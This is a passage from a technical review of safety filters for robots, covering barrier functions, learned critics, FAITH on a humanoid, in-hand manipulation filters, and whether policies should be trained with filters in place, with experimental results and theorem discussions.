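The simplest critic-based filter passes the controller's command through if the critic rates it safe, and otherwise runs the backup actor. This resembles model predictive shielding, but uses a network's estimate instead of a simulated recovery.

Researchers often train these filters against an adversary, another network that learns to push the simulated robot in the most damaging way. *MAGICS* (2024) describes a test of such a filter on a real Unitree Go2, in which the filter directly controlled the robot's 12 motors while people tugged at it to make it fall. The robot withstood the tugs for the full 25 seconds, with forces peaking above 120 newtons, and did better than it did with ISAACS, an earlier adversarial method. The training provably converges to a point where neither network can gain from a small change to itself. This guarantee doesn't cover large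 changes, so a very different pattern of tugs might still make the robot fall.

Gameplay filters, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues developed for four-legged robots, rely less on the critic's number. While the robot is running, they simulate a short game in which the fallback policy tries to keep the robot safe and the adversary tries to make it fail. If the simulated robot stays safe, the filter allows the controller's command. This checks the fallback in the robot's current situation, but only against one learned opponent in one simulator, so the robot could still fail under other disturbances.

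### Barriers from adversarial training

A switching filter acts at the last moment, when a small error in the critic may leave no room to recover. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the critic earlier. Their critic Q(x,u,d) also takes a disturbance d, such as a shove. The filter picks the command closest to the controller's that satisfies

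min over d of Q(x,u,d) ≥ βV(x)

where V(x) is the safety value against the worst disturbance and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a command may use up at most a tenth of the remaining safety value in one step. This is the barrier condition for a robot that acts in discrete steps.

Oh and colleagues prove that the exact V is a valid barrier function for the largest set of states that any controller could protect against those disturbances. The best fallback command gives a worst-case Q equal to V, and V is at least βV when V is positive, so an acceptable command always exists. V is still nonnegative after any acceptable command, so the same argument applies at the next step.

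The theorem covers systems with any number of state variables, and the filter needs no equations of motion at run time. But the theorem assumes the exact V and the true worst disturbance, while the actual filter approximates both with neural networks. For these networks, Oh and colleagues prove only a local result. If the learned adversary is the worst among similar adversaries, the filter satisfies the condition against all of them.

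The filter was tested on a simulated Go2 with 36 state variables and 12 commands. The adversary could apply up to 50 newtons anywhere on the torso, and a trial counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% without a filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the barrier condition. With the switching filter, the robot kept alternating between walking and recovering, so it barely moved forward.

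The gap between 38% and 100% is good evidence that the way a filter uses its critic matters a great deal. The 100% was measured against one trained adversary. On a pendulum with two state variables, the learned safe set nearly matched the true one computed on a grid, but nobody can make that comparison for the Go2.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends the idea to tasks that the robot must complete safely. A Go2 had to jump a 25-centimetre gap, land and then stay safe, in simulation and on hardware. An earlier type of filter often got the robot across but did not account for what happened after landing, so the robot could still fall. The new filter had a significantly higher success rate than both of the alternatives tested.

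### Learning the coefficients of a quadratic program

The filter from Oh and colleagues is not a QP filter, because a neural network's output is generally not linear in the command. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, keep the quadratic program and learn its coefficients. Their networks take the state x and output three things: an estimate V(x) of the safety value, a row a(x) with one entry per command, and a number b(x), the highest rate of change of V that any allowed command can achieve. The command must satisfy

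a(x)u − M(x) + b(x) ≥ −αV(x)

where M(x) is the largest value of a(x)u′ over all allowed commands u′. This is the usual barrier constraint A + Bu ≥ −αh, with a(x) in place of B and b(x) − M(x) in place of A. For the cart moving towards the wall at speed v, the exact values are a = −v, M = v and b = 0. The left-hand side is then −v(1 + u), the same expression that the hand-derived barrier 1 − p − v²/2 gave.

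Because M(x) accounts for the motor limits, the program has a solution whenever b(x) + αV(x) is zero or more. The exact safety value guarantees this in every safe state, but learned values do not. When no solution exists, the filter applies the command that should raise V fastest. Kim and Kim counted how often the program had no solution in a million decisions after training. This never happened on a double integrator or on two kinds of inverted pendulum, but it happened in 0.2343% of decisions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three motors.

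They prove that the updates for V and for its rate of change are each contractions if the other stays fixed. In practice the two networks are trained together, so the proofs do not cover the finished filter. The results for small systems are encouraging. On the double integrator, the learned value matched the exact one for time steps from 0.005 to 0.1 seconds. When Kim and Kim used the filter while training controllers for Hopper and a double pendulum, it greatly reduced failures, and a switching version of it did much worse.

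The systems in these tests are all much smaller than a humanoid. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns a filter with the structure of a quadratic program, by building a solver's steps into the network. This structure allows a separate program to verify the filter.

### Training a network to output the correction

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply a learned filter to all 29 joints of a humanoid. They replace the optimization at run time with a network that takes the state and the controller's command u₀ and outputs a correction. To train it, they minimize

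‖u − u₀‖² + λ max{0, δ − Q(x,u)}

where u is the corrected command and δ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalizes commands that the critic rates below the margin. Training starts with a small λ and raises it, so that safety gradually takes priority.

Unlike a quadratic program, this method returns a command even when none is safe. The penalty then favours the command with the highest Q, which should keep the violation as small as possible. If training found the exact minimum, the chosen command's Q would be at most D²/λ below the highest available, where D is the largest distance between two allowed commands.

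To help keep the critic accurate, Zhang and colleagues store old near-misses and violations so that it does not forget them as the controller improves. They also let the backup actor run the robot in some training episodes so that the critic learns the consequences of the actor's commands.

On a double integrator, FAITH kept the system safe from every start where this was possible, and its return (total reward) was within 1% of the best achievable. But safety depended on λ. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter of its value, only 0.01% of episodes from those starts stayed safe. Under a penalty, a controller can still break the constraint if it gains enough by doing so.

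They also compared the network with a direct search that sampled 1,025 commands and picked the closest acceptable one. The search was 18 times slower. In a simulated driving task, the search kept 96.88% of episodes safe, compared with 100% for the network.

### FAITH on a humanoid

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues simulated a Unitree G1 near regions that represent people. The robot sensed these regions with a simulated 64-beam laser scan. A trajectory counted as safe if no part of the robot's 31 links entered a region. Falling over did not count as unsafe, since the aim was to protect people.

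In Walking-Avoid, the robot follows velocity commands from a standing start. Push-Avoid adds a push at the beginning. The alternative was a reduced-order filter on the walking velocity, with a safety radius of 0.4 metres. The filter is most cautious at a gain of 0, which never allows the robot to move closer to a region. Each row of the table covers 4,096 trajectories per task. The last column gives the deepest intrusion, averaged over the Push-Avoid episodes where every method failed.

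| Filter | Walking: safe | Walking: return | Push: safe | Push: return | Push: intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 m |
| Reduced-order, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 m |
| Reduced-order, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 | 0.175 m |
| Reduced-order, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 | 0.165 m |
| Reduced-order, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 | 0.166 m |
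| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 m |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH cut the number of unsafe trajectories from 804 to 2 and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The two most cautious reduced-order filters were just as safe but had returns 8% and 11% lower than FAITH's. But with a gain of 1, the reduced-order filter had almost the same return as FAITH and only 12 unsafe trajectories. So a well-tuned filter on a two-variable model did nearly as well as one that controls every joint.

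The task partly explains this. The regions are infinitely tall columns, so the robot never has to reach over or around anything, and a wide safety radius is enough to keep its arms clear. A filter that corrects each joint should have a larger advantage at a table or in a crowded room, but Zhang and colleagues did not test either setting.

In Push-Avoid, FAITH kept 38 more of 4,096 trajectories safe than the best alternative, a gain of less than one percentage point, even though a reduced-order model cannot represent a fall. Its return was 31% lower because the robot gave up its balance to fall away from the person. Falling may be the right choice next to a person, but not for a robot carrying something heavy or hot. When every method failed, FAITH's intrusions were the shallowest on average, although they varied widely between episodes.

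The comparison is between whole systems, because FAITH's walking policy was trained with its filter on, while the reduced-order filters were paired with a policy trained without a filter.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same networks on a real G1, with boxes in place of the person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes. After a strong push, it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. These were demonstrations, with no count of successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting, a finite λ and learning errors.

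### Holding on to an object

The most extensive hardware test of a learned filter used a robot hand. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a 16-joint hand to move an object into a requested position and orientation without dropping it. They used a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck, and tested the hand in six orientations, including palm down. The tests covered 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours of robot time.

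Their filter has no safety critic of the kind described above. A network adds a correction to the controller's 16 commands, and at each step until the object falls it earns a reward of

1/(1 + w‖correction‖²/16)

The network therefore gets the most reward by keeping hold of the object with small corrections. The weight w is one of its inputs, so an engineer can make the filter more or less cautious after training. On the real hand, Chuang and colleagues set w to 0.5.

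With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 over 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a depth camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46, but the result depended heavily on the object. Wineglass drops fell only from 51 to 40, while drops of the other three objects fell from 37 to 6 in total.

Chuang and colleagues also compared their filter with two critic-based filters in simulation, using the rubber duck. Without a filter, the hand reached 92.1% of goals and dropped the duck in 9.1%.

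| Filter | Goals reached | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Correction network | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Critic with a barrier condition | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Critic with switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

The switching filter did worst, as it had on the quadruped. The comparison does not show that critics are worse in general, because it covers only one object and the critics used a different training algorithm from the correction network. None of these filters comes with a proof, but the drop counts on the real hand reflect the effects of sensor noise, delays and friction that a simulator may get wrong.

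### Learned shields with probabilistic bounds

Some researchers accept that a learned filter will make mistakes and try to bound their effect. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the learning agent a budget for its expected total cost, which rises with each violation. A shield uses a learned critic to estimate the lowest cost that can follow each action. If the agent's planned mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in enough of the safest action to bring the expected cost within it. For example, if a risky action costs 1, a safe one costs nothing and the budget is 0.5, the agent may take the risky action up to half the time.

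Their theorem says that the expected discounted cost never exceeds

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. This holds even during training, but the bound is only as good as the critic. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which doubles a budget of 10. Nobody can measure the largest error over every state of a humanoid. The theorem also limits an average, so it allows occasional serious violations as long as they are rare enough.

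In tests on six simulated tasks, the shielded agent stayed within its budget throughout training for two running robots with a speed limit. On the harder of the navigation tasks, it came close to the budget and exceeded it in some runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield does not rule out the best policy within the budget, up to the critic's error, but their proof covers only systems without randomness.

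*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Before each action, the shield samples many possible futures from this model and counts how many contain a violation. If the estimated risk over the next n steps is too high, a backup policy acts instead.

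The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables. To estimate the risk to within ε with probability 1 − η, it is enough to sample

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/η)

futures. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 740 samples for a pendulum or a humanoid. But the theorem also requires an accurate world model in every state. For a forecast 20 steps long, the model's one-step probability for any event may be wrong by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, which may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space.

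Tests of the shield used simulated vehicles that rely on camera images to steer around hazards. In the simplest task, the shielded agents averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations over a million training steps, depending on the version, compared with 24,996 for an agent that used penalties alone. The shield cut violations by roughly half but could not prevent thousands of them, because the agent starts with an untrained world model and backup policy.

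## View four: train the task policy with the filter

Engineers usually design a filter independently of the controller so that they can change either one freely. The fourth view holds that the drawbacks of this independence outweigh its benefits, and that the task policy should be trained with the filter. A policy trained without the filter keeps producing commands that the filter has to change, and each change can put the robot in a state that never came up in training. Some researchers go further and argue that a well-trained policy no longer needs the filter on the robot.

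Mohnot and colleagues saw the problem on a real Unitree G1 whose tracking network had been trained without the filter. The robot had to reach along a path that entered a protected region around a basketball. When the filter held the hand back, the tracking error grew, and the network responded by reaching forward again. In five of ten trials, the robot thrashed so violently that an operator had to stop it.

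Policies that copy demonstrations have a similar problem. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier-function filter often pushed the simulated robot into states missing from the demonstrations, and the policy had trouble recovering. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a 51% higher task success rate. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same failure in networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot commands, and addresses it by collecting more varied demonstrations.

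### Why the smallest correction can be a poor one

A QP filter keeps the change to the current command as small as possible, but it ignores what happens to the task afterwards.

Suppose a robot moves on a plane and the filter sets its velocity directly. Its goal is directly behind a round obstacle, and the policy always drives straight at the goal at 1 metre per second. With a gain of 1, a robot 0.1 metres from the obstacle may approach it at no more than 0.1 metres per second. The safe command closest to the policy's keeps the direction and cuts the speed to 0.1, a correction of size 0.9. The robot therefore creeps towards the obstacle and never gets round it. Adding a sideways speed of 1 metre per second would take it past the obstacle, but that correction has size 1.35, and the filter makes the smallest correction that is safe.

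A policy trained with the filter on earns little reward for creeping. It can learn to steer sideways earlier, which leaves the filter little to correct.

### When filtering costs no performance

Engineers often assume that a filter must reduce the performance a policy can reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an ideal filter does not. Their theorem calls a command safe if every state that could follow it lies in the largest control-invariant set. It has four premises:

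1. The largest control-invariant set is not empty and includes its own edge. (The theorem also needs some technical conditions on the states and commands.) If arbitrarily hard shoves were possible, no humanoid state might qualify, and the set could be empty.

2. Every training episode starts inside this set.

3. The robot's dynamics and the reward do not change over time, and the reward is bounded.

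4. The filter is perfect and does not change over time. A perfect filter always outputs a safe command, and it leaves every safe command unchanged.

Under these premises, the robot stays safe throughout training, whatever actions the policy outputs. A learning algorithm that provably converges in ordinary environments also converges with the filter on, and the best filtered policy achieves as much reward as the best safe policy.

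The last result follows from comparing two equations. Write φ(x,u₀) for the filter's output in state x when the policy proposes u₀, and W(x) for the highest expected return from x. With the filter on,

W(x) = max over u₀ of {r(x, φ(x,u₀)) + γE[W(x′)]}

Here r is the reward for one step, γ discounts later rewards, and E averages over the possible next states x′. The equation for the best safe policy is the same, except that it has no filter and its maximum runs over safe commands only. A perfect filter never outputs an unsafe command, and the policy can obtain any safe command by proposing it. Both maxima therefore run over the same set of commands. The equation has only one solution, so the two returns are equal.

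The theorem applies to the policy and the filter together. A policy can be optimal under the filter while constantly proposing unsafe commands, so the theorem does not justify removing the filter later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections by that filter.

The fourth premise fails for the filters used on humanoids. Even a valid barrier function can produce an imperfect filter, such as the QP filter that blocked some of the cart's safe actions. The robot stays safe, but its policy is optimal only among those the filter permits. Yun and colleagues prove that PS2-RL can reach the best policy its backup controller can certify, but another safe policy may do better.

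A filter with a learned critic can also let unsafe commands through, and then the safety result fails too. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to an idealized version of FAITH. The theorem assumes a fixed filter, but FAITH's actual filter is approximate and keeps changing during training. The theorem does not quantify how much performance would be lost with a nearly perfect filter.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with two driven wheels. One simulated a learned fallback for up to 100 steps and checked that the car could come to a stop. It had no violations during five training runs on each of two tasks. The other relied on a learned safety value and had some violations, though fewer than two standard algorithms without a filter. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded the return of those algorithms. These results support the theorem's main message,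 but a humanoid in mid-stride can't make itself safe simply by stopping, as the car can.

### Training with the filter and adding it later

The FAITH experiments directly tested training through the filter on the Car-Circle task, in which a simulated car earns reward for driving fast around a circle without leaving a bounded area. The task policy trained through the filter had a return of 19.20 and was safe in every episode, compared with a return of 8.96 and 98.44% safe episodes for the policy trained without accounting for the filter's corrections.

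In this comparison, the filter changes along with the policy, because FAITH learns its filter from the data that the policy produces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unadapted policy filled the data with unsafe commands, which made a good filter harder to learn. They also trained a new policy through a finished, frozen filter. That policy had a return of 18.46 with no unsafe episodes, so a policy can adapt to a filter learned from another policy's data. Each result averages only three training runs, and the return of 8.96 varied widely between them.

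The quadrotor test of PS2-RL gives a cleaner comparison because both policies used the same filter and backup controller. One policy had trained through the filter. The other had learned to follow the somersault path without any safety mechanism, and Yun and colleagues added the filter only for the test. Both stayed safe in all 1,000 episodes, but the policy trained through the filter had 41–45% smaller errors in position, speed and orientation.

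Without the filter, the policy trained with it crossed the ceiling in every episode, and its highest point averaged 0.49 metres above the ceiling. Its position error also rose from 0.50 to 0.84 metres, even though it could now follow the part of the path above the ceiling. The policy had come to depend on the filter's corrections to follow the path as well as to stay below the ceiling.

### Can the filter come off after training?

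Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, reach a different result with a different kind of training. They filter the policy's commands in simulation and also penalize unsafe proposals. In the notation of the QP filter, where m is the margin by which a proposed command u₀ satisfies the barrier condition, they add to the reward

min{m, 0} + exp(−‖u₀ − u‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term penalizes proposals that break the condition. The second penalizes the size of the correction, by at most 1. The constant σ sets how large a correction must be before this penalty levels off.

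They tested the parts of this method on a robot that must reach a goal on a plane without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse after the filter was removed than a policy with no safety training. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. Adding the filter to the penalty prevented collisions during training and helped more under disturbances, where the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. But even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

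Yang and colleagues also trained walking policies for the 12 leg joints of a G1. The safety functions used two simple models, a point that must keep its distance from a cylinder and a foot that must not hit the next stair. With no filter running, the real robot steered around obstacles when its velocity command pointed into them. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, including steps 0.3 metres high on which a robot using a policy without the safety training caught its feet. The demonstrations are impressive, but they include no count of successes and failures and no comparison with the same robot running its filter.

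The penalty addresses a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A filter that picks the closest safe command maps many unsafe proposals to the same output. For the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the filter with a gain of 1 turns every proposal above −0.775 into −0.775. Full acceleration and gentle braking then lead to the same motion and the same reward, so without a penalty on the correction, the policy has no reason to prefer gentle braking.

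PS2-RL has no such penalty, and aliasing affects its training more directly. The training calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the filtered command, and adjusts the policy accordingly. For the cart, that change is zero whenever the filter is active. With several motors, it is zero in the direction of the correction, which is the direction the policy would need to learn. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in this kind of training than when the filter was part of the environment, but that a suitable penalty could remove the difference.

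The tasks also differ. The quadrotor's reward has no safety term, so it favors following the reference path even through the ceiling. The quadrotor's training also started from a policy that had learned to fly this path without a filter. In the navigation task, collisions reduce the reward and the goal is in free space, so the reward favors avoiding obstacles even without the filter.

A velocity-controlled robot is also easier to keep safe than a quadrotor, which must begin to slow its climb well before the ceiling. Nobody has varied all these factors one at a time. The navigation results make the missing penalty the best-supported explanation, but a penalty might not have been enough on the quadrotor. In the main PS2-RL experiments, a high penalty without a filter kept nearly every episode safe, but with about twice the position error.

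*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) puts CBF-RL through a harder test. Without its filter, a single simulated robot among four obstacles collided in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots that sensed only their surroundings, the rate was 4.7% when they controlled their velocity and 44.0% when they controlled their acceleration. When each robot could observe the whole scene, the rates were 20.7% and 67.3%. The higher rates under acceleration control suggest that success on a velocity-controlled robot is weak evidence of success on one that has to brake in advance.

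They point to a second cause, besides aliasing. A working filter keeps the robot away from near-collisions, so the training data contain almost none, and an unfiltered policy that drifts into one has never learned how to respond. Their method therefore creates artificial near-collision states, uses the filter to compute a safe command for each, and trains the policy to imitate those commands. The policy also learns only from the commands that the robot executed, so training never attributes the result of the filter's correction to the unsafe command that the policy proposed.

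For velocity-controlled robots, they prove how far such a policy can cross its safety limit. Suppose it never misses the barrier condition by more than ν. In a time step Δt, any existing violation shrinks by a factor of 1 − αΔt and grows by at most νΔt. A robot that starts with h ≥ 0 then always satisfies

h ≥ −ν/α

With a gain of 1 and a shortfall of at most 0.05 metres per second, the robot can cross the limit by at most five centimetres, which a margin around each obstacle can cover. Establishing ν for every state the robot will reach is difficult because training measures only the average error over states the engineers chose.

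These policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing, but with the whole scene in view, three robots among four obstacles still collided in 7.3% or 8.3% of episodes, depending on how the robots moved.

Removing the filter makes most sense for large teams of robots. For 20 robots, the joint quadratic program took 16.9 milliseconds, while each robot's policy took 0.6 milliseconds. Computing time is a weaker reason on a single humanoid, where whole-body filters are fast enough. Yang and colleagues also argue that noisy state estimates make a filter unreliable on a real robot, whereas a policy can learn to allow for noise. That is a reason to train the policy well, but an engineer could still keep the filter as a backup. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) keeps the filter and aims for the best performance with it on.

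### Fine-tuning a humanoid for its filter

Mohnot and colleagues also keep the filter. Their method, CoFiT, continues training an already working humanoid tracking network with a whole-body filter active. They argue that training with the filter on is not enough if the network's inputs don't indicate where the constraints are. If an obstacle could lie just left or just right of the hand's path, a network with the same inputs in both cases must output the same motion, which will be wrong in one of them.

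CoFiT therefore gives the network a short description of the nearest constraint:

- the value of h and its rate of change;
- the direction in which a change of command would move the robot away from violation;
- the margin left in the barrier condition.

The filter has already computed these numbers. The network also receives a short history of them and of the filter's recent corrections. Penalties discourage large corrections, proposals that break the barrier condition, and reliance on the solver's slack.

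The main simulations used household motions with obstacles near or in the robot's path. The filter was on in every test. Violation time is the share of time steps in which the robot broke any constraint.

| Further training | TWIST2: violation time | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: violation time | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 23.75% | 4.08 cm | 20.45% | 7.11 cm |
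| Filter only | 19.31% | 3.77 cm | 14.20% | 12.63 cm |
| Filter and penalties | 15.48% | 5.45 cm | 13.38% | 13.57 cm |
| Filter and constraint description | 5.01% | 3.54 cm | 12.40% | 12.53 cm |
| CoFiT | 1.71% | 4.33 cm | 11.27% | 13.07 cm |

Compared with filter-only training, CoFiT cut violation time by 91% for TWIST2 and 21% for SONIC. For TWIST2, training with the filter on helped little by itself, and most of the improvement came from the description of the constraint. In a separate test with spherical obstacles, describing only the direction or only the margin was no better than giving no description, but describing both greatly reduced violations.

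SONIC gained less than TWIST2 from training with the filter, and its tracking worsened more, with error rising by more than five centimetres once the filter was included. Mohnot and colleagues suspect this is because SONIC, unlike their version of TWIST2, receives no feedback about its position in the room, but they have not tested this.

Tests on the real G1 compared CoFiT with continued training without the filter, using the basketball task and ten trials per method. For TWIST2, violation time fell from 46.85% to 8.13%, tracking error fell from 9.38 to 7.55 centimetres, and the operator no longer had to stop any trial. For SONIC, violation time fell from 7.64% to 5.24%, but this difference was smaller than the typical variation between trials. SONIC's tracking error more than doubled, from 5.45 to 12.17 centimetres.

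## Where the views part: whether the guarantee holds on a real robot

The theorem behind the QP filter requires a valid barrier function, an allowed command that satisfies the barrier condition, a correct model, fast sampling and accurate state estimates. Supporters of all four views accept the theorem but disagree about which of these requirements a humanoid can meet and what the filter should do when one fails.

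### A barrier that ignores the motors

Take the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 again. Full braking would stop it at 0.82, well short of the wall. Suppose the engineer doesn't work out the stopping distance, and instead builds a high-order barrier from h = 1 − p with gains of 2 and 1:

h₂ = 2(1 − p) − v = 0.2

Both h and h₂ are positive, so the cart starts inside the set that the high-order barrier is meant to protect. The condition on the command is

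u ≤ 2(1 − p) − 3v = −1.4

The brakes can only reach an acceleration of −1, so the quadratic program has no solution, although braking at −1 would have been enough to stop in time. In the same state, the barrier that includes the stopping distance, 1 − p − v²/2, requires only −0.775.

The same formula can also be too lenient. If the cart is 4.4 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, the condition is u ≤ −0.2. Gentle braking satisfies it, but the cart needs 4.5 metres to stop even at full braking. The quadratic program still has a solution, so the engineer gets no warning that a crash is already unavoidable.

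Reduced-order barriers have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of cart, with a wall on each side, and trained policies through a filter that limited the cart's speed to a gain times its distance from the wall. The policy stayed safe from 99.95% of the starting states where safety was possible with a gain of 0.5, but from none of them with a gain of 3. At a speed of 1, following the limit takes a deceleration equal to the gain, but this cart can't decelerate faster than 1.

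For cruise control, engineers make sure the optimization problem has a solution by including the minimum braking distance in the constraint. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, in *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions*, note that this does not scale well to high-dimensional systems and propose two learning methods instead. One tunes the gains so that the problem has a solution in as many situations as possible. The other samples states near an obstacle, checks whether the problem has a solution at each one, and trains a classifier on the results. The classifier's boundary becomes an additional barrier. This helps with obstacles such as a rectangle in front of a vehicle that can't move sideways, where one choice of gains may not work from every starting point. However, the classifier may be wrong about states that were not sampled.

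The case for the backup approach is strongest on motor limits, because the approach simulates the recovery with the robot's real limits. Learned safety functions can also account for them. *V-OCBF* (2025) describes a barrier learned with the limits included, and its quadratic program rarely lacked a solution in experiments. This is encouraging, but the result covers only the states the system visited. Kim and Kim's learned filter also accounted for motor limits, yet its program occasionally had no solution on a one-legged robot.

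### When the command drops out of the constraint

Relative degree can differ between the control inputs of one robot. A quadrotor's thrust affects its vertical acceleration, the second derivative of its height. Turning the quadrotor only redirects the thrust, so the turning rate first appears in the third derivative. A high-order barrier on height therefore contains the thrust but not the turning rate. This is why the conventional barrier in the somersault test of Yun and colleagues could not use rotation to stay below the ceiling.

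Relative degree can also change as the robot moves. When the quadrotor is on its side, its thrust doesn't affect its height, so the constraint contains no command.

Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, studied this problem with a two-variable model fitted to a real quadrotor. Their barrier function was

h = 1 − 1.31p² − 4v²

The command's effect on h is proportional to v. When v is zero, every command satisfies the condition, so the filter passes on whatever the controller proposes. In continuous time this would last only an instant, but a computer holds each command until the next update. When v is close to zero, the correction can instead become very large, because its smallest possible size is |m|/‖B‖, where m is the margin and B shrinks with v.

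In a simulation, the controller always proposed a command of −0.1, and the filter ran 1,000 times a second. The filtered command swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set.

Brunke and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- Add a term to the quadratic program that pulls the command towards a known safe controller, more strongly as B gets smaller.
- Rotate or shift the safe set, so that B vanishes only where the task controller is already safe.
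- Replace the ellipse with several flat-sided barriers whose B never vanishes.

The first remedy stopped the rapid switching in simulation and kept the system inside the set. It depends on a backup controller, so it combines a handwritten filter with part of the first view's approach.

### Constraints that conflict

A robot may be able to satisfy each of its constraints separately and still have no command that satisfies them all. Suppose the cart must brake at 0.775 or harder to avoid the wall, but must brake no harder than 0.5 because another cart is following closely. The motors could meet either requirement, but no command meets both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an exact test for whether a single quadratic barrier always leaves a command available when the motors are unlimited. It also warns that testing several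 barriers one at a time does not show that they are compatible.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) shows that some command satisfies all the constraints if their rows B are linearly independent and the motors can produce unlimited force. A humanoid with 29 motors can have at most 29 independent rows, but its joint limits alone produce 58 constraints. Many of these will never conflict in practice, since a joint is rarely near both its limits, but this result can't prove that.

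Humanoid filters therefore usually include a slack variable t, which measures how far the solver may relax a constraint:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + ρt subject to A + Bu ≥ −αh − t, with t ≥ 0 and u allowed

The penalty ρ is large, so the solver uses slack only when it has to. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), a paper on uncrewed boats, describes slack as enlarging the safe set just enough for the boat to make its best effort. This may be needed when wind or currents have pushed two boats so close together that the original program has no solution.

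Slack guarantees that the program returns a command, but the command may be unsafe, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out. With a large penalty, the cart's high-order filter uses a slack of 0.4 at v = 0.8 and brakes at −1, and the cart stops in time. From the same position at v = 1.2, the filter uses a slack of 1.6 and again brakes at −1, but the cart hits the wall. The amount of slack is also an unreliable warning, since in the earlier example at 3 metres per second, the slack was zero when the crash was already unavoidable.

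*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) points out that raising the penalty on slack can't make a robot with limited deceleration brake harder. For its own system, the paper proves that the slack has a finite upper bound and shows how to choose a larger separation between robots to compensate for the slack. More generally, if a valid barrier's slack never exceeds t_max, h cannot fall below −t_max/α. An engineer could add a safety margin of t_max/α, but would first have to prove the bound on the slack.

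Morton and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee for their humanoid filters. They list slack, limited motors, discrete-time updates and imperfect models among the common departures from the theory, and say that many of these invalidate any formal guarantee. Slack does so because the theorem requires dh/dt ≥ −αh at every moment, and slack allows commands that break this condition. They still consider barrier functions very useful for what they call softer notions of safety, and the filters' low violation rates in simulation support that.

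A backup filter has a real advantage here, because its backup command remains available without slack for as long as the robot can recover.

### When no safe command exists

A hard push can put the robot in a state from which no controller could keep it safe. The theorem of Yun and colleagues assumes that the robot starts in a recoverable state and that the model has no disturbances, so it does not cover what happens after such a push.

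Learned filters can be trained for states where no command is safe. In these states, FAITH aims for the command with the smallest predicted peak violation. In the test with the two walls, 350 of the 4,096 sampled starting states were already unrecoverable. FAITH braked immediately from these states, and its average peak violation was 0.1499, the same as the mathematically optimal controller's. The humanoid trained this way gave up its balance to fall away from a person.

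Slack in a quadratic program limits how badly the command breaks the barrier condition at the present moment, while FAITH's critic estimates the worst violation over the whole future. FAITH's approach is better suited to a robot that is about to fall. But it measures harm only by how far the robot enters a protected region, so a shallow but violent collision could score better than a deeper, gentle one. Zhang and colleagues did not assess impact force or the injury it might cause.

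### Looking only one step ahead

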